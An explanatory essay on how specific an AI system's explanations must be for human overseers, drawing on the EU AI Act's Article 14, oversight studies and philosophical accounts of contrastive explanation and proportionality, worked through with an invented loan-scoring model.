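# How specific an AI's explanation must be for human oversight: contrastive why-questions and the evidence from overseers

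## What an overseer asks, and three kinds of answer

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch an AI system at work and step in when it goes wrong. Banks, hospitals and public authorities use AI systems to score loan applicants, read scans and sort benefit claims. Their overseers often cannot see how a system produced an output, so they depend on explanations of why it did. Some explanations only name a factor in the decision. Others also give the direction of its effect, or state what would have changed the result. Philosophers have long argued about how specific a good explanation should be, and more recently experimenters have tested different kinds of explanation on people who had to predict, check or correct an AI system. How much detail overseers need depends mainly on what they are trying to do.

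### Overseers and their four tasks

An overseer is a person who must predict, check, correct or stop an AI system. The person its decisions affect is usually someone else. An applicant rejected by a bank may also want an explanation, but she wants it to contest the refusal or do better next time, and she has no power over the system.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. In their example, radiologists and emergency doctors at a hospital use an AI tool that estimates the probability of bleeding in each head scan. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and safety officers watch for drift, a change in the system's performance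 over time. Gaube and colleagues call it real-time oversight when a person corrects or halts one output before it does harm, and systemic oversight when people review many outputs together and then retrain or redesign the system. A further layer, compliance oversight, enforces legal and contractual duties.

Monitoring and intervening each contain two tasks, and the knowledge that serves one of them may be useless for the next.

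An overseer who monitors a system has to predict what it will do with the next case, to know where to look and when to take over, and also has to spot decisions that are wrong or biased. A person can easily be able to do one of these and not the other. Someone who has noticed that an automatic grader gives high marks to long answers can predict its marks quite well without having checked whether any of them is deserved. Someone else can see that a particular mark is wrong by reading the student's answer, but have no idea how the grader will mark the next one.

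An overseer must first decide whether to intervene, because the overseer may be the one who is mistaken. Gaube and colleagues count overriding faulty outputs while leaving sound ones alone as the most demanding form of effective oversight. An overseer who intervenes must then say what to fix. Reversing one refusal does not help the next applicant in the same position, so someone must also find the fault in the data, the rule or the threshold.

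In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check the points the system had given in two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred other approaches, such as learning the grader's strengths and weaknesses and then looking for points it had awarded unjustly, or concentrating on borderline cases. One of the four needs that emerged from the discussions was insight into the system's capabilities and how it makes decisions. The workshops did not test whether an explanation would have helped participants catch more errors.

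Catching errors seems to be hard even for people who know the field. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission, concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. But missing information was probably not the only problem, since participants in the follow-up interviews put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

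That last finding shows a limit to what any explanation can do. Faas and colleagues adopt an earlier analysis by Sterz and colleagues, which says an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it, control over their own conduct (which a tired or drunk overseer lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. An explanation supplies knowledge, but it cannot give a clerk the authority to overrule the system or a reason to want to.

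### What Article 14 expects

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these abilities into a legal requirement. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a category that the Act defines by listing products and uses. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to 27 July 2026, obliges the provider of such a system to deliver it in a form that lets overseers do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

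- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it so as to detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it with a stop button or something similar.

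The text refers almost explicitly to spotting errors, deciding whether to intervene, and the danger of overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. It also implies prediction, because nobody can recognise performance as unexpected without having expected something else. The task of saying what to fix has the least support. The text mentions "addressing" anomalies, but it does not require that the overseer be able to trace them to a cause.

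Article 14 also does not prescribe any kind of explanation. Its only guidance is that correct interpretation should take account of, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". Under that wording, a provider could supply either a bare list of factors or a full account of what would have changed each decision, and the test would be whether the overseer can then interpret the output and act on it. The law therefore leaves open how detailed an explanation should be, which is largely an empirical question.

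The requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

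Lending is among the Annex III uses. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that scores a person's creditworthiness from their payment behaviour and income, to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. A bank that introduced such a system in 2028 would have to assign it overseers with the five abilities above.

### Fact, foil and contrast class

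Miller (2018) reports in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social science research on explanation, that people tend to ask "why?" about events they find abnormal or unexpected. According to the survey, they use the answers to build a stable picture of someone or something, which they then use for prediction and control. A surprised overseer has an alternative in mind, the outcome they expected, but their question seldom mentions it.

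The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated this in 1981 with a story about the American bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. (The exchange probably never took place; the philosophy blog Evolving Thoughts describes it as apocryphal.) Sutton's reply is true, and it explains why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocery shops. But the priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than leading an honest life. The reply doesn't explain that, because it takes for granted that Sutton was going to rob something.

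Three terms help describe the misunderstanding. The *fact* is what happened, which here is that Sutton robbed banks. The *foil* is the alternative that the questioner compares it with, as in "why this rather than that?" For the priest the foil is an honest life, and for Sutton it is a different target. The *contrast class* is the full set of alternatives, including the fact, that the question presupposes. Sutton's contrast class contains banks, shops and other places to rob, but not an honest life. The first two terms come from Peter Lipton and the third from Bas van Fraassen, philosophers who each built a theory of explanation around such contrasts.

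Sutton and the priest could have sorted the matter out by talking for another minute. An overseer reading an explanation on a screen often can't ask a follow-up question, and the display's designer has already chosen a foil, perhaps without noticing.

### A loan model and two applicants

A small invented loan model shows what is at stake, because anyone can check every claim about it by arithmetic. The model gives each applicant a score

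S = I + A × (10 − D)

where I is income and D is debt, both in thousands, and A is the number of open credit accounts. It approves an applicant who scores 60 or more, refers the case to a person from 35 up to 60, and refuses below 35.

Income adds to the score, while the other two inputs, debt and the number of open accounts, interact. Each open account adds points if the applicant owes less than 10,000, which makes the bracket positive, and subtracts points if the applicant owes more, which makes it negative. For anyone with an account, each thousand owed lowers the score by one point per account.

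| Applicant | Income (I) | Debt (D) | Accounts (A) | Score (S) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 15 | 2 | 40 + 2 × (−5) = 30 | refused |
| Ben | 40 | 5 | 4 | 40 + 4 × 5 = 60 | approved |

Suppose a loan officer oversees the model and asks why it refused Ana. The fact is the refusal, but the officer may have any of several foils in mind. The officer may have expected the model to refer Ana to a person, or to approve her outright. The officer may instead be comparing Ana with Ben, another applicant, who earns the same and whom the model approved. Or, if the model approved Ana a year ago, the officer may be asking why it refused her this time. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber classify contrasts in the same way, as contrasts within one object, between two objects, or within one object over time.

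If the officer expected a referral, the full question is "Why did the model refuse Ana rather than refer her to a person?" The officer might receive any of the following answers.

*Factor naming* means stating only that something counted in the decision, as in "Ana's debt was a factor." This is true, and the officer learns from it that the model uses debt. But the same statement would be just as true of Ben, whose debt was a factor in his approval.

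A *directional claim* adds which way the factor pushed the outcome, as in "Ana's debt lowered her score." The officer then knows that Ana would have scored higher if she had owed less, but not how much less she would have had to owe to be approved, or whether owing less would have changed the decision at all. If she had owed 14,000, for example, she would have scored 32 and still have been refused.

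A *counterfactual contrast* gives a change that would have produced a stated different outcome: "If Ana had owed 12,500 or less, with the same income and accounts, the model would have referred her to a person." At a debt of 12,500, her score is 40 + 2 × (−2.5), which is exactly 35.

The counterfactual contrast contains two departures from what happened, which are easy to confuse. Miller calls the alternative outcome the "foil" and the case in which the cause is different the "counterfactual". Here the foil is the referral and the counterfactual is the smaller debt. If the foil changes, the counterfactual has to change too. If the officer had expected an approval, the answer would be that Ana needed to owe nothing, since only then does her score reach 40 + 2 × 10 = 60. An officer told only that "a lower debt would have changed the outcome" would have to guess whether that meant a debt of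 12,500 or no debt.

In this example, each answer includes the information in the weaker ones. An officer who knows that owing 12,500 would have brought a referral can work out that debt counted, and that it counted against Ana, but cannot work out a stronger answer from a weaker one. The counterfactual contrast is still far from a full account of the refusal. An income of 45,000 would also have taken Ana to 35, and an officer who hears only about the debt does not learn that.

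### Form and fineness

The answers so far have differed in the form of the claim, but they can also differ in how specifically they describe the factor. For example, an explanation may refer only to Ana's borrowing, a broader term that covers both her debt and her open accounts.

| Form of the claim | Coarse description | Finer description |
|---|---|---|
| Factor naming | Her borrowing was a factor. | Her debt of 15,000 was a factor. |
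| Directional claim | Her borrowing lowered her score. | Her debt of 15,000 lowered her score. |
| Counterfactual contrast | With less borrowing, the model would have referred her. | With a debt of 12,500 or less, the model would have referred her. |

An explanation can have one kind of detail without the other. "Her debt of 15,000 was a factor" gives an exact figure but makes the weakest of the three claims. "With less borrowing, the model would have referred her" makes the strongest claim but is too vague for an officer to use safely, because it is true for some smaller debts and false for others, such as 14,000, which still leads to a refusal. Philosophers use the term "proportionality" when they discuss how specific a description must be to identify what made the difference, and when it becomes needlessly specific.

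American credit law requires a lender to be specific about its reasons for refusing an applicant, but is lenient about the form those reasons take. Regulation B, a federal rule against discrimination in lending, governs these reasons. According to its Appendix C, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US regulations, a lender may not simply tick the closest reason on a standard form. A lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would be too broad. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" even where "too short a period of residence" would be more informative.

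That may be tolerable for an applicant, who knows that the lender said no and can usually guess that a longer residence would have been better. It is riskier for an overseer, whose job includes finding out whether the model treats a factor the way people assume. Ana had too many open accounts. With one fewer, she would have scored 35 and her application would have gone to a person. But if her notice gave "number of open accounts" as a reason, most readers would probably think she had too few, or perhaps too short a credit history.

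## How the alternative in mind decides what is relevant

Whether an explanation of Ana's refusal should mention her open accounts depends on what the loan officer expected instead. With one fewer account, the model would have referred her application to a person, but even with none, it would not have approved her. Citing the accounts is therefore a good answer for an officer who expected a referral but misleads one who expected an approval, even though both ask about the same refusal. Philosophers of explanation have tried to specify how the alternative a questioner has in mind determines which causes are relevant.

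### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

"Why did Adam eat the apple?" can be a different question depending on which word is stressed. Someone who stresses "apple" wants to know why Adam chose that fruit and not another. Someone who stresses "eat" may want to know why he didn't hand it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the second question. Van Fraassen builds his theory on this observation in *The Scientific Image* (1980), and traces it to an unpublished paper by Bengt Hansson that circulated in 1974.

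In van Fraassen's theory a why-question consists of three things, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩:

- P, the *topic*, is the fact that the question is about.
- X is the contrast class, which contains the topic and its alternatives.
- R, the *relevance relation*, fixes what sort of thing may count as a reason.

The contrast class alone does not determine the relevance relation, which is the kind of reason the asker wants. Suppose a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. "Because the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb" is true, but the father probably wanted to hear "because we're expecting company". If the two of them were rewiring the house and the light came on unexpectedly, the answer about the switch would be the useful one. The contrast is on rather than off in both cases, but the father wants a motive in the first and a mechanism in the second. Likewise, a loan officer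 who asks why the model refused Ana may want to know which of her figures counted, or why the bank set the threshold at 35.

People who want different sorts of reason also hold different things constant. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a mechanic blames a fatal car crash on the brakes, and a town planner blames it on the shrubs that blocked the driver's view. The mechanic imagines better brakes on the same road, while the planner imagines a clearer road for the same car. Both are right, but their answers do not combine into a fuller one, because each varies what the other holds constant.

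An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives it is committed to four claims: P is true, every other member of X is false, A is true, and A is the sort of reason that R requires. Sometimes the question rests on a mistake, and the questioner needs a correction instead. Suppose the model referred Ana to a person, and a clerk then turned her down. An officer who asks why the model refused her should be told that the clerk did, because a list of her figures would reinforce the mistake.

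An answer can meet all these conditions and still be poor. Van Fraassen grades answers by how likely A is to be true, how strongly A *favours* the topic over its alternatives, and whether a rival answer does better or makes A irrelevant. He measures favouring by setting aside the knowledge that the topic happened, which would give it a probability of 1 regardless, and comparing the probabilities across the contrast class with and without A. In his example, there are a thousand possible outcomes. Ten of them, including the one that occurred, start with a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.01. The answer lowers the probability of the actual outcome to 0.09 but leaves each of the 999 alternatives at about 0.0009. The answer favours the actual outcome because, although slightly less likely than before, it is now about 100 times as likely as any alternative.

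Van Fraassen admits he is less confident about this part of his theory. He gives no formula for favouring, and he concedes that he can say little about which background knowledge to use. The loan model shows why that matters. Suppose an officer knows the scoring rule and Ana's income and debt, and then learns that she has two accounts. The officer can now deduce that the model refused her, and that it neither referred nor approved her. By van Fraassen's rule, an answer earns the highest marks when it implies the topic and rules out the alternatives, so "Because she has two accounts" gets full marks whichever outcome the officer expected. But at her level of debt, no number of accounts could have brought an approval, so the officer could rule out approval before learning about the accounts. Comparing the probabilities before and after the answer would reveal this, but van Fraassen uses that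 comparison only for answers that fall short of full marks.

### The charge that anything explains anything

Salmon and Kitcher (1997) criticize the relevance relation more harshly in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, first published in 1987. They argue that van Fraassen's theory leads to "anything goes" unless he limits what may count as relevant. Their example, as Lloyd and Anderson (1993) retell it in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, is the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year. If the relevance relation is the influence of the stars, a true description of the planets' positions that day counts as a relevant answer, and an astrologer might derive the date from it.

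Lloyd and Anderson, who credit the point to Alan Richardson, reply that the critics overlooked a restriction. Van Fraassen writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and lets the context choose only among factors that meet this condition. Accepted science does not recognise astral influence, so the right response is to reject the question.

The reply works against astrology, but it relies on accepted science to exclude the bad answers, and the theory of why-questions doesn't determine which science we should accept. Lloyd and Anderson accept the further consequence that a person with no scientific grounds for ruling out astral influence should not reject the question.

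An overseer has an advantage over someone explaining an assassination, because the overseer can often rerun the AI system with different inputs. The loan model computes its score from income, debt and accounts, so Ana's star sign makes no difference to the score, even if the officer is interested in it. The officer's interests should affect only which of the factors used by the model an explanation mentions. If a display also took the factors themselves from the officer's expectations, its explanations would agree with whatever the officer already believed.

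### Lipton's Difference Condition

When India suffers a famine, a peasant may blame the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may blame the government for failing to stockpile food. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton suggests that they are answering different questions. The drought may explain why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of food reserves may explain why there was one in India rather than in other countries.

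Lipton's main test case is paresis, a brain disease that develops in a minority of people with untreated syphilis. Suppose Smith has paresis and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill if only Smith had syphilis, but not if Jones had it too, even though it is a cause of Smith's illness in both cases. Van Fraassen makes the same point with a town mayor who has paresis. The mayor's untreated syphilis explains to his mother why he fell ill and her other sons did not, but it doesn't explain to the members of his country club why he fell ill and they did not, because they all have the same medical history.

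Lipton's *Difference Condition*, quoted in Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), is the rule behind these verdicts. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite something that caused P and show that nothing corresponding to it happened in the case where Q failed to occur. Smith had syphilis, and there is no corresponding event in Jones's history.

The word "corresponding" separates the Difference Condition from a rival proposal by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis required only that an explanation cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. He explained why he went to Monash University in 1979, rather than to Oxford, by saying that Monash had invited him. Lipton objects that Lewis's test would accept this explanation even if Oxford had also invited him, since an invitation from Monash would not have caused a trip to Oxford. The Difference Condition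 would reject it in that case, because Oxford's invitation would correspond to Monash's.

Comparing two real cases helps anyone who does not know how a system works. A person who asks only what would have had to be different for Smith to stay healthy has endless possibilities to consider. Taking Jones as the foil narrows them, because it holds fixed everything the two men have in common, including similarities nobody has noticed. An officer who compares Ana with another applicant narrows the possibilities in the same way, without needing a list of the model's inputs.

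Lipton leaves several problems open, including which absences count as corresponding ones. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that does not help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lavelle and Botterill (2013), in *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*, argue that a seemingly trivial amendment to the Difference Condition is enough to separate the few absences that explain something from the indefinitely many that do not. Two cases also usually differ in several ways at once, and Lipton does not settle what an explanation should cite when the differences work together or against each other.

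### Imagined foils and real ones

Jones is a real person who stayed healthy, but the referral that Ana's officer expected never happened. Of Van Bouwel and Weber's three types of contrast, only the one within a single object has an imagined foil. In a contrast between two objects, or within one object over time, both outcomes occurred. According to Miller, the philosopher Petri Ylikoski calls the second outcome a *surrogate* because it stands in for a claim about what might have happened in the first case.

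The type of contrast affects what an overseer must find out. To answer "Why did the model refuse Ana rather than refer her?", the overseer must work out what the model would have done with other inputs. The overseer can start from two records on file if the question is "Why did the model refuse Ana but approve Ben?" When the contrast is over time, the model may have changed. If last year the bank approved everyone who scored 30 or more, Ana's application would have passed then with the same figures. Nothing on her form explains why it failed this year, so an officer who looked only at the form would try to correct the wrong thing.

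### Miller's definitions, step by step

Miller turns the Difference Condition into formal definitions that apply to AI systems. He uses *structural causal models*, which are sets of variables with equations that show how some depend on others. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, one overwrites its value and recomputes everything that depends on it. The loan example fits this form, since Ana's application supplies her income, debt and number of accounts, the score depends on these three, and the outcome depends on the score.

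He starts from a definition of *actual cause* by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, in a version that Halpern later simplified. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if:

- the facts and the outcome both occurred;
- the outcome would not have occurred if the variables in the set had taken some other values while certain other variables stayed as they were;
- no smaller set would pass the same test.

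Ana's two accounts pass, because the model would not have refused her if she had had only one. A *partial cause* is any part of an actual cause.

A contrastive cause is a pair. It gives the values that some variables actually had, and the different values that the same variables have in a case where the foil comes about. Miller sets five conditions for questions of the form "why this rather than that?":

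1. The actual values are a partial cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not occur.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, the alternative values are a partial cause of the foil.
4. The actual values and the alternative values have none in common.
5. The set of variables is as large as it can be without breaking the other conditions.

Condition 4 draws on Lipton's idea, which Miller illustrates with a toy program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders by five features. Bees and flies both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, but in Miller's table a bee has four wings and a stinger, while a fly has two wings and no stinger. A full answer to "Why did the program label this a bee?" would cite all five features. An answer to "Why a bee rather than a fly?" would cite only the wings and the stinger, because bees and flies share the other three features.

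Miller's informal summary refers to the *minimum* number of changes that would make the foil true, while condition 5 requires as many variables as possible. The two agree in the insect example because both changes are needed to get a fly. An insect with two wings and a stinger matches nothing in the table, so the program would label it "unknown".

Miller, again following Halpern and Pearl, counts a cause as an explanation only if the person asking was uncertain about it. An officer with Ana's file open already knows her debt and the number of her accounts, but probably does not know the scoring rule. Miller's more general definition allows an explanation to include part of the model's workings, which for this officer could be the rule that an applicant who owes more than 10,000 loses points for each account.

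When the contrast is between two real cases, the second case replaces the hypothetical situation in condition 3. The two cases may come from different versions of the model, and the explanation can then cite an equation that changed between them.

### Ana against two foils, and against Ben

The table below varies one of Ana's figures at a time. A figure explains the contrast if some change to it alone would have produced the foil.

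| Figure changed | Refused rather than referred (foil needs 35) | Refused rather than approved (foil needs 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Explains: with 1 account, 40 + 1 × (−5) = 35 | Does not explain: with no accounts, 40 + 0 = 40 |
| Debt | Explains: at 12,500, 40 + 2 × (−2.5) = 35 | Explains: at zero, 40 + 2 × 10 = 60 |
| Income | Explains: at 45,000, 45 + 2 × (−5) = 35 | Explains: at 70,000, 70 + 2 × (−5) = 60 |

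All three figures explain why the model refused Ana rather than referring her. When the foil is an approval, the accounts are no longer relevant. Each account takes five points off her score, so closing both would raise it by only ten, to 40, which is not enough for approval. Ana, the model and the refusal are the same in both columns.

This test is stricter than Miller's definition, because his condition 3 lets the hypothetical situation differ from the real one in other ways too. The model would approve an applicant with Ana's income, a debt of 5,000 and four accounts, but not the same applicant with only three accounts, so having four accounts is a partial cause of the approval. Read literally, the definition therefore counts Ana's having two accounts instead of four as a contrastive cause of her refusal rather than approval. This is partly right, since more accounts would help her if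 she owed less. But an officer would be wrong to conclude that the model had marked her down for having too few accounts, because at her present debt, two more would lower her score from 30 to 20.

Ben is the applicant with a debt of 5,000 and four accounts. He and Ana earn the same, so only debt and accounts are relevant to the question "Why did the model refuse Ana but approve Ben?" With Ben's debt and her own two accounts, Ana would score 40 + 2 × 5 = 50, and the model would refer her to a person. With Ben's four accounts and her own debt, she would score 40 + 4 × (−5) = 20, which is lower than her actual score. Neither change alone would get her the loan, but with both she would score 60 and be approved.

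Lipton left open this problem of several differences. Miller's definition for two real cases deals with it by returning both debt and accounts. He also proves that substituting all the differing values at once produces the other outcome, as it does here. An explanation that listed the two differences separately, as though each had kept Ana from approval by itself, would mislead the officer.

By contrast, if Ben had Ana's debt but kept his own four accounts, he would score only 20 and the model would refuse him. So debt alone explains why the model did not refuse Ben as it refused Ana, but not why it did not approve Ana as it approved Ben. The Difference Condition cannot separate these questions by itself, because the gap between the applicants' debts is the same whichever applicant one starts from. Someone also has to check whether the decision changes when one applicant's figure replaces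 the other's.

### Whether the contrast adds anything

The philosophers John Worrall and David-Hillel Ruben doubted that contrasts add anything to ordinary causal explanation. One reason for doubt is that a complete explanation of an event also seems to explain why the alternatives did not happen. If a theory implies that a flame burns yellow, it also implies that the flame does not burn green. Another reason is that a contrast may be only two facts joined together. According to Miller, the philosopher Dennis Temple held that "Why P rather than Q?" simply means "Why P and not Q?", and Ruben likewise defined a contrastive explanation as a conjunction of two events' histories.

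Lipton replies to the argument from completeness that an explanation can be complete enough to imply what happened and still leave out the cause the questioner wanted. A typical scientific derivation of why the mercury in a thermometer rose also shows why it did not fall. But it probably does not show why the mercury rose rather than breaking the glass, because it assumes that the glass held.

Miller applies Lipton's reply to the conjunction argument to the insect program. Someone who knows only that a picture shows four wings cannot fully explain why the program labelled it a bee, because the label also depended on other features. But that person can fully explain why the label was "bee" rather than "fly". If the contrastive question were two ordinary questions joined by "and", it would be at least as hard to answer as either one, but here it is easier.

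These replies show that a contrastive question can differ from a plain one, but not that it introduces new causes. The doubters are right to the extent that anyone with the loan model's formula and Ana's figures can work out the right answer for every foil. Van Fraassen could accept this, since he says that an all-knowing being would have all the information needed to answer any why-question, but that the information would not in itself be an explanation.

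The contrast helps select the relevant causes, which matters a great deal to someone who has to repair something. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a full derivation of why. Many of the causes in it also make the car run normally, so removing one might stop the engine. He would learn more about what to fix if he were told why the car smokes *instead of running normally*. An overseer diagnosing a large AI system has the same difficulty, since most of what produces a bad output also produces the good ones.

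Egler (2021) extends the point from explanation to understanding in *Why understanding-why is contrastive*. He argues that when people say someone understands why something happened, they mean that the person understands why it happened rather than some alternative. If so, an officer could understand why the model refused Ana rather than referred her, without understanding why it refused rather than approved her. The claim that an overseer understands a decision would then be incomplete until someone names the alternative.

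Selecting causes by a single contrast can also leave out relevant ones. *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation* reports a study in which 340 adults could best predict an outcome by noticing patterns along several dimensions. Committing to one explanatory contrast made it harder for them to discover the other patterns. The same could happen to an overseer who has to predict a system's behaviour. A loan officer who only ever asked why the model refused people with large debts would learn, correctly, that each extra account had lowered their scores, and might then expect Ben's four accounts to lower his.

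## How finely a cause should be described

A loan officer can use Lipton's Difference Condition to work out that Ana's debt is worth citing, but not how to describe it. She owed 15,000, but it is also true that she owed more than 12,500 and that her finances were poor. An explanation could use any of these descriptions, and each would give the officer a different idea of what would have got her a referral. Philosophers have studied the choice between such descriptions mainly through an example about a pigeon.

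### Too fine and too vague

In an example Stephen Yablo published in 1992, a pigeon has learned to peck at red targets and no others. Somebody shows it a scarlet target, and it pecks. "Because the target was scarlet" and "because the target was red" are both true, but the second seems the better explanation. The exact shade did not matter, since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too.

Yablo calls what the second explanation gets right *proportionality*. By his definition, which Woodward (2018) quotes in *Explanatory autonomy*, a property must pass two tests to be proportional to an effect. First, if the property had been absent, a broader property would not have been enough for the effect. Second, if the property was present, the effect would have happened even if the property had taken a different specific form. Red passes both tests, but scarlet fails the first, because the pigeon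 would still have pecked at a target that was red without being scarlet. "Coloured" fails the second, because a blue target is coloured and the pigeon ignores it.

Weatherson's *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem* gives an example of how a cause can be described too specifically or too generally. Sam is vomiting after eating a carton of raw eggs. One could explain this by saying that Sam ate a carton of raw eggs bought at midday, that Sam ate a carton of raw eggs, or that Sam either ate a carton of raw eggs or drank a bottle of vodka. Weatherson finds the first explanation too strong, the third too weak and the second just right. The *Goldilocks problem* is to explain why the second is better than the other two.

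The obvious principles lead to either too much detail or too little. If an explanation should locate an event in its causal history, adding the time of purchase improves it, and David Lewis did hold that the most detailed explanation is really the best. If an explanation should cover as many cases as possible, "eggs or vodka" is better than "eggs". A third principle is to drop every detail without which the outcome would still have happened. That removes the time of purchase, but also the eggs, because Sam would also have vomited after the vodka.

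Michael Strevens, whose book Weatherson is discussing, proposes that an explanation should leave out as much detail as possible while the possibilities it covers still form one connected range. Brick throws at speeds between 5 and 30 miles per hour form such a range, but the eggs and the vodka don't, because there are no cases in between. Weatherson doubts that this works in economics. Oil firms that bid for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico made large profits on average if they already drilled in an adjacent area, and roughly broke even otherwise. A simple model of the auction explains this pattern if the firms bid as the model's equilibrium requires. But they might do so because they calculate well, because they fear that their plans will leak, or because firms that bid differently went out of business. These possibilities are physically unconnected, so Strevens's test seems to reject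 a good explanation.

### Woodward's proportionality

James Woodward addresses the problem with *interventionism*, a theory that defines causes by what would happen if someone changed them. An intervention on X is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. In given circumstances, X causes Y if some intervention changing X from one value, x₁, to another, x₂, would change Y from y₁ to a different value, y₂.

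Scarlet and red both meet this condition, because replacing the target with a blue one would have stopped the pecking. Woodward therefore uses proportionality to rank causal claims that are already true. In his 2010 version, a proportional description of a cause gives accurate information about when the effect would have been different and no other information, so every alternative state of the cause goes with a change in the effect.

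A causal claim can fall short in two ways, which Woodward calls *falsity* and *omission*. "Because it was scarlet" is false if it implies that any other colour would have stopped the pecking. If it implies only that some other colour would have, it is true but omits that crimson would not have stopped it.

### Franklin-Hall's dilemma

*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) argues that interventionists cannot justify describing a cause as "red" rather than more narrowly or more broadly. Their rules either cannot rank "red" above "scarlet" or favour a description so broad that it explains almost nothing.

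The first half of the argument is that whether scarlet is a proportional cause depends on the alternative to it. If the alternative is cyan, the cause has two values, scarlet and cyan, and a change from one to the other always changes whether the pigeon pecks. That satisfies both (a) and (b), so proportionality gives no reason to prefer red. The same is true whenever we pair the exact state that occurred with an exact state that would have prevented the effect. If a car crashes at 50 miles per hour on a bend where the highest safe speed is 30, "50 rather than 20" is as proportional as "over 30".

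An interventionist might respond by demanding *exhaustivity*, meaning that the values of the cause must cover all the circumstances that could have produced the effect or its absence. Red and not-red cover more than scarlet and cyan do. But the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had offered it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. "Red, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" is therefore more exhaustive than "red", and so should be better. By the same standard, an ecologist explaining a shortage of rabbits would have to cite foxes or floods or hunters or influenza or an earthquake, rather than just an increase in foxes. Franklin-Hall says that explanations at such heights of abstraction induce "a kind of explanatory hypoxia".

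Woodward also values *stability*, the extent to which a causal relationship survives changes in its surroundings. Red at first seems a more stable cause than the long list, because every item on the list needs its own background conditions. The pigeon needs light to see the target, for example, and moving air to smell the food. Franklin-Hall answers by writing those conditions into the cause: "red in good light, or food in moving air, or …". The resulting claim is exhaustive and perfectly stable, but it amounts to saying that the pigeon was in one of the situations in which it pecks.

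A similar explanation is available for the loan model: "The model refused Ana because her income, debt and accounts formed one of the combinations that score below 35." This is true, and the same explanation holds for every applicant the model refuses. A screen that displays only "score too low" gives this kind of explanation, and an officer can do very little with it.

### The replies of Blanchard and Woodward

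Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that Franklin-Hall misunderstands what interventionists should want from exhaustivity. In his view, an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome rather than list everything that could have caused it.

If the pigeon pecked because the target was red rather than not red, then a cyan target would have stopped it. The red explanation therefore contains everything in the scarlet-or-cyan explanation and more. The long list does not improve on the red explanation in the same way. It implies that the pigeon would not have pecked if someone had changed the colour and also made sure that nobody fed, tickled or stimulated it, but it does not imply that changing the colour alone would have been enough to stop it.

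Blanchard calls possibilities *alternatives* if they exclude each other, as a target's being scarlet excludes its being cyan. He calls them *distinct* if they are logically independent, like tickling a pigeon and showing it a red target. He thinks an explanation improves when it covers more alternatives, but not when it adds distinct causes.

So far this shows only that the long list is not better. To show that it is worse, Blanchard adds a principle of *specificity*. Suppose a broad explanation amounts to "A or B or C", and that changing A alone would have altered the outcome, while changing B or C alone would not. Then, other things being equal, it is better to cite A, because the broad explanation also suggests intervening on B or C. Blanchard also applies his principles to a case where Suzy breaks a window by throwing a rock at 3.8 metres per second. Any speed over 3 would have broken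 it. "Over 3" is a better explanation than "3.8", which leaves out other speeds that would have broken the window. It is also better than "over 3, or a bomb went off", since there was no bomb to prevent.

Woodward accepts the scarlet-and-cyan objection and restates proportionality. When explanations of the same effect use different variables and meet the minimal condition, we should, other things being equal, prefer those that more fully represent what the effect depends on without implying dependencies that don't exist. The new version drops requirement (b), partly because of a counterexample by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. If X = 3 and X = 22 both produce Y = 6, it would be absurd to call "X = 3 caused Y = 6" defective just because X = 22 would have had the same effect.

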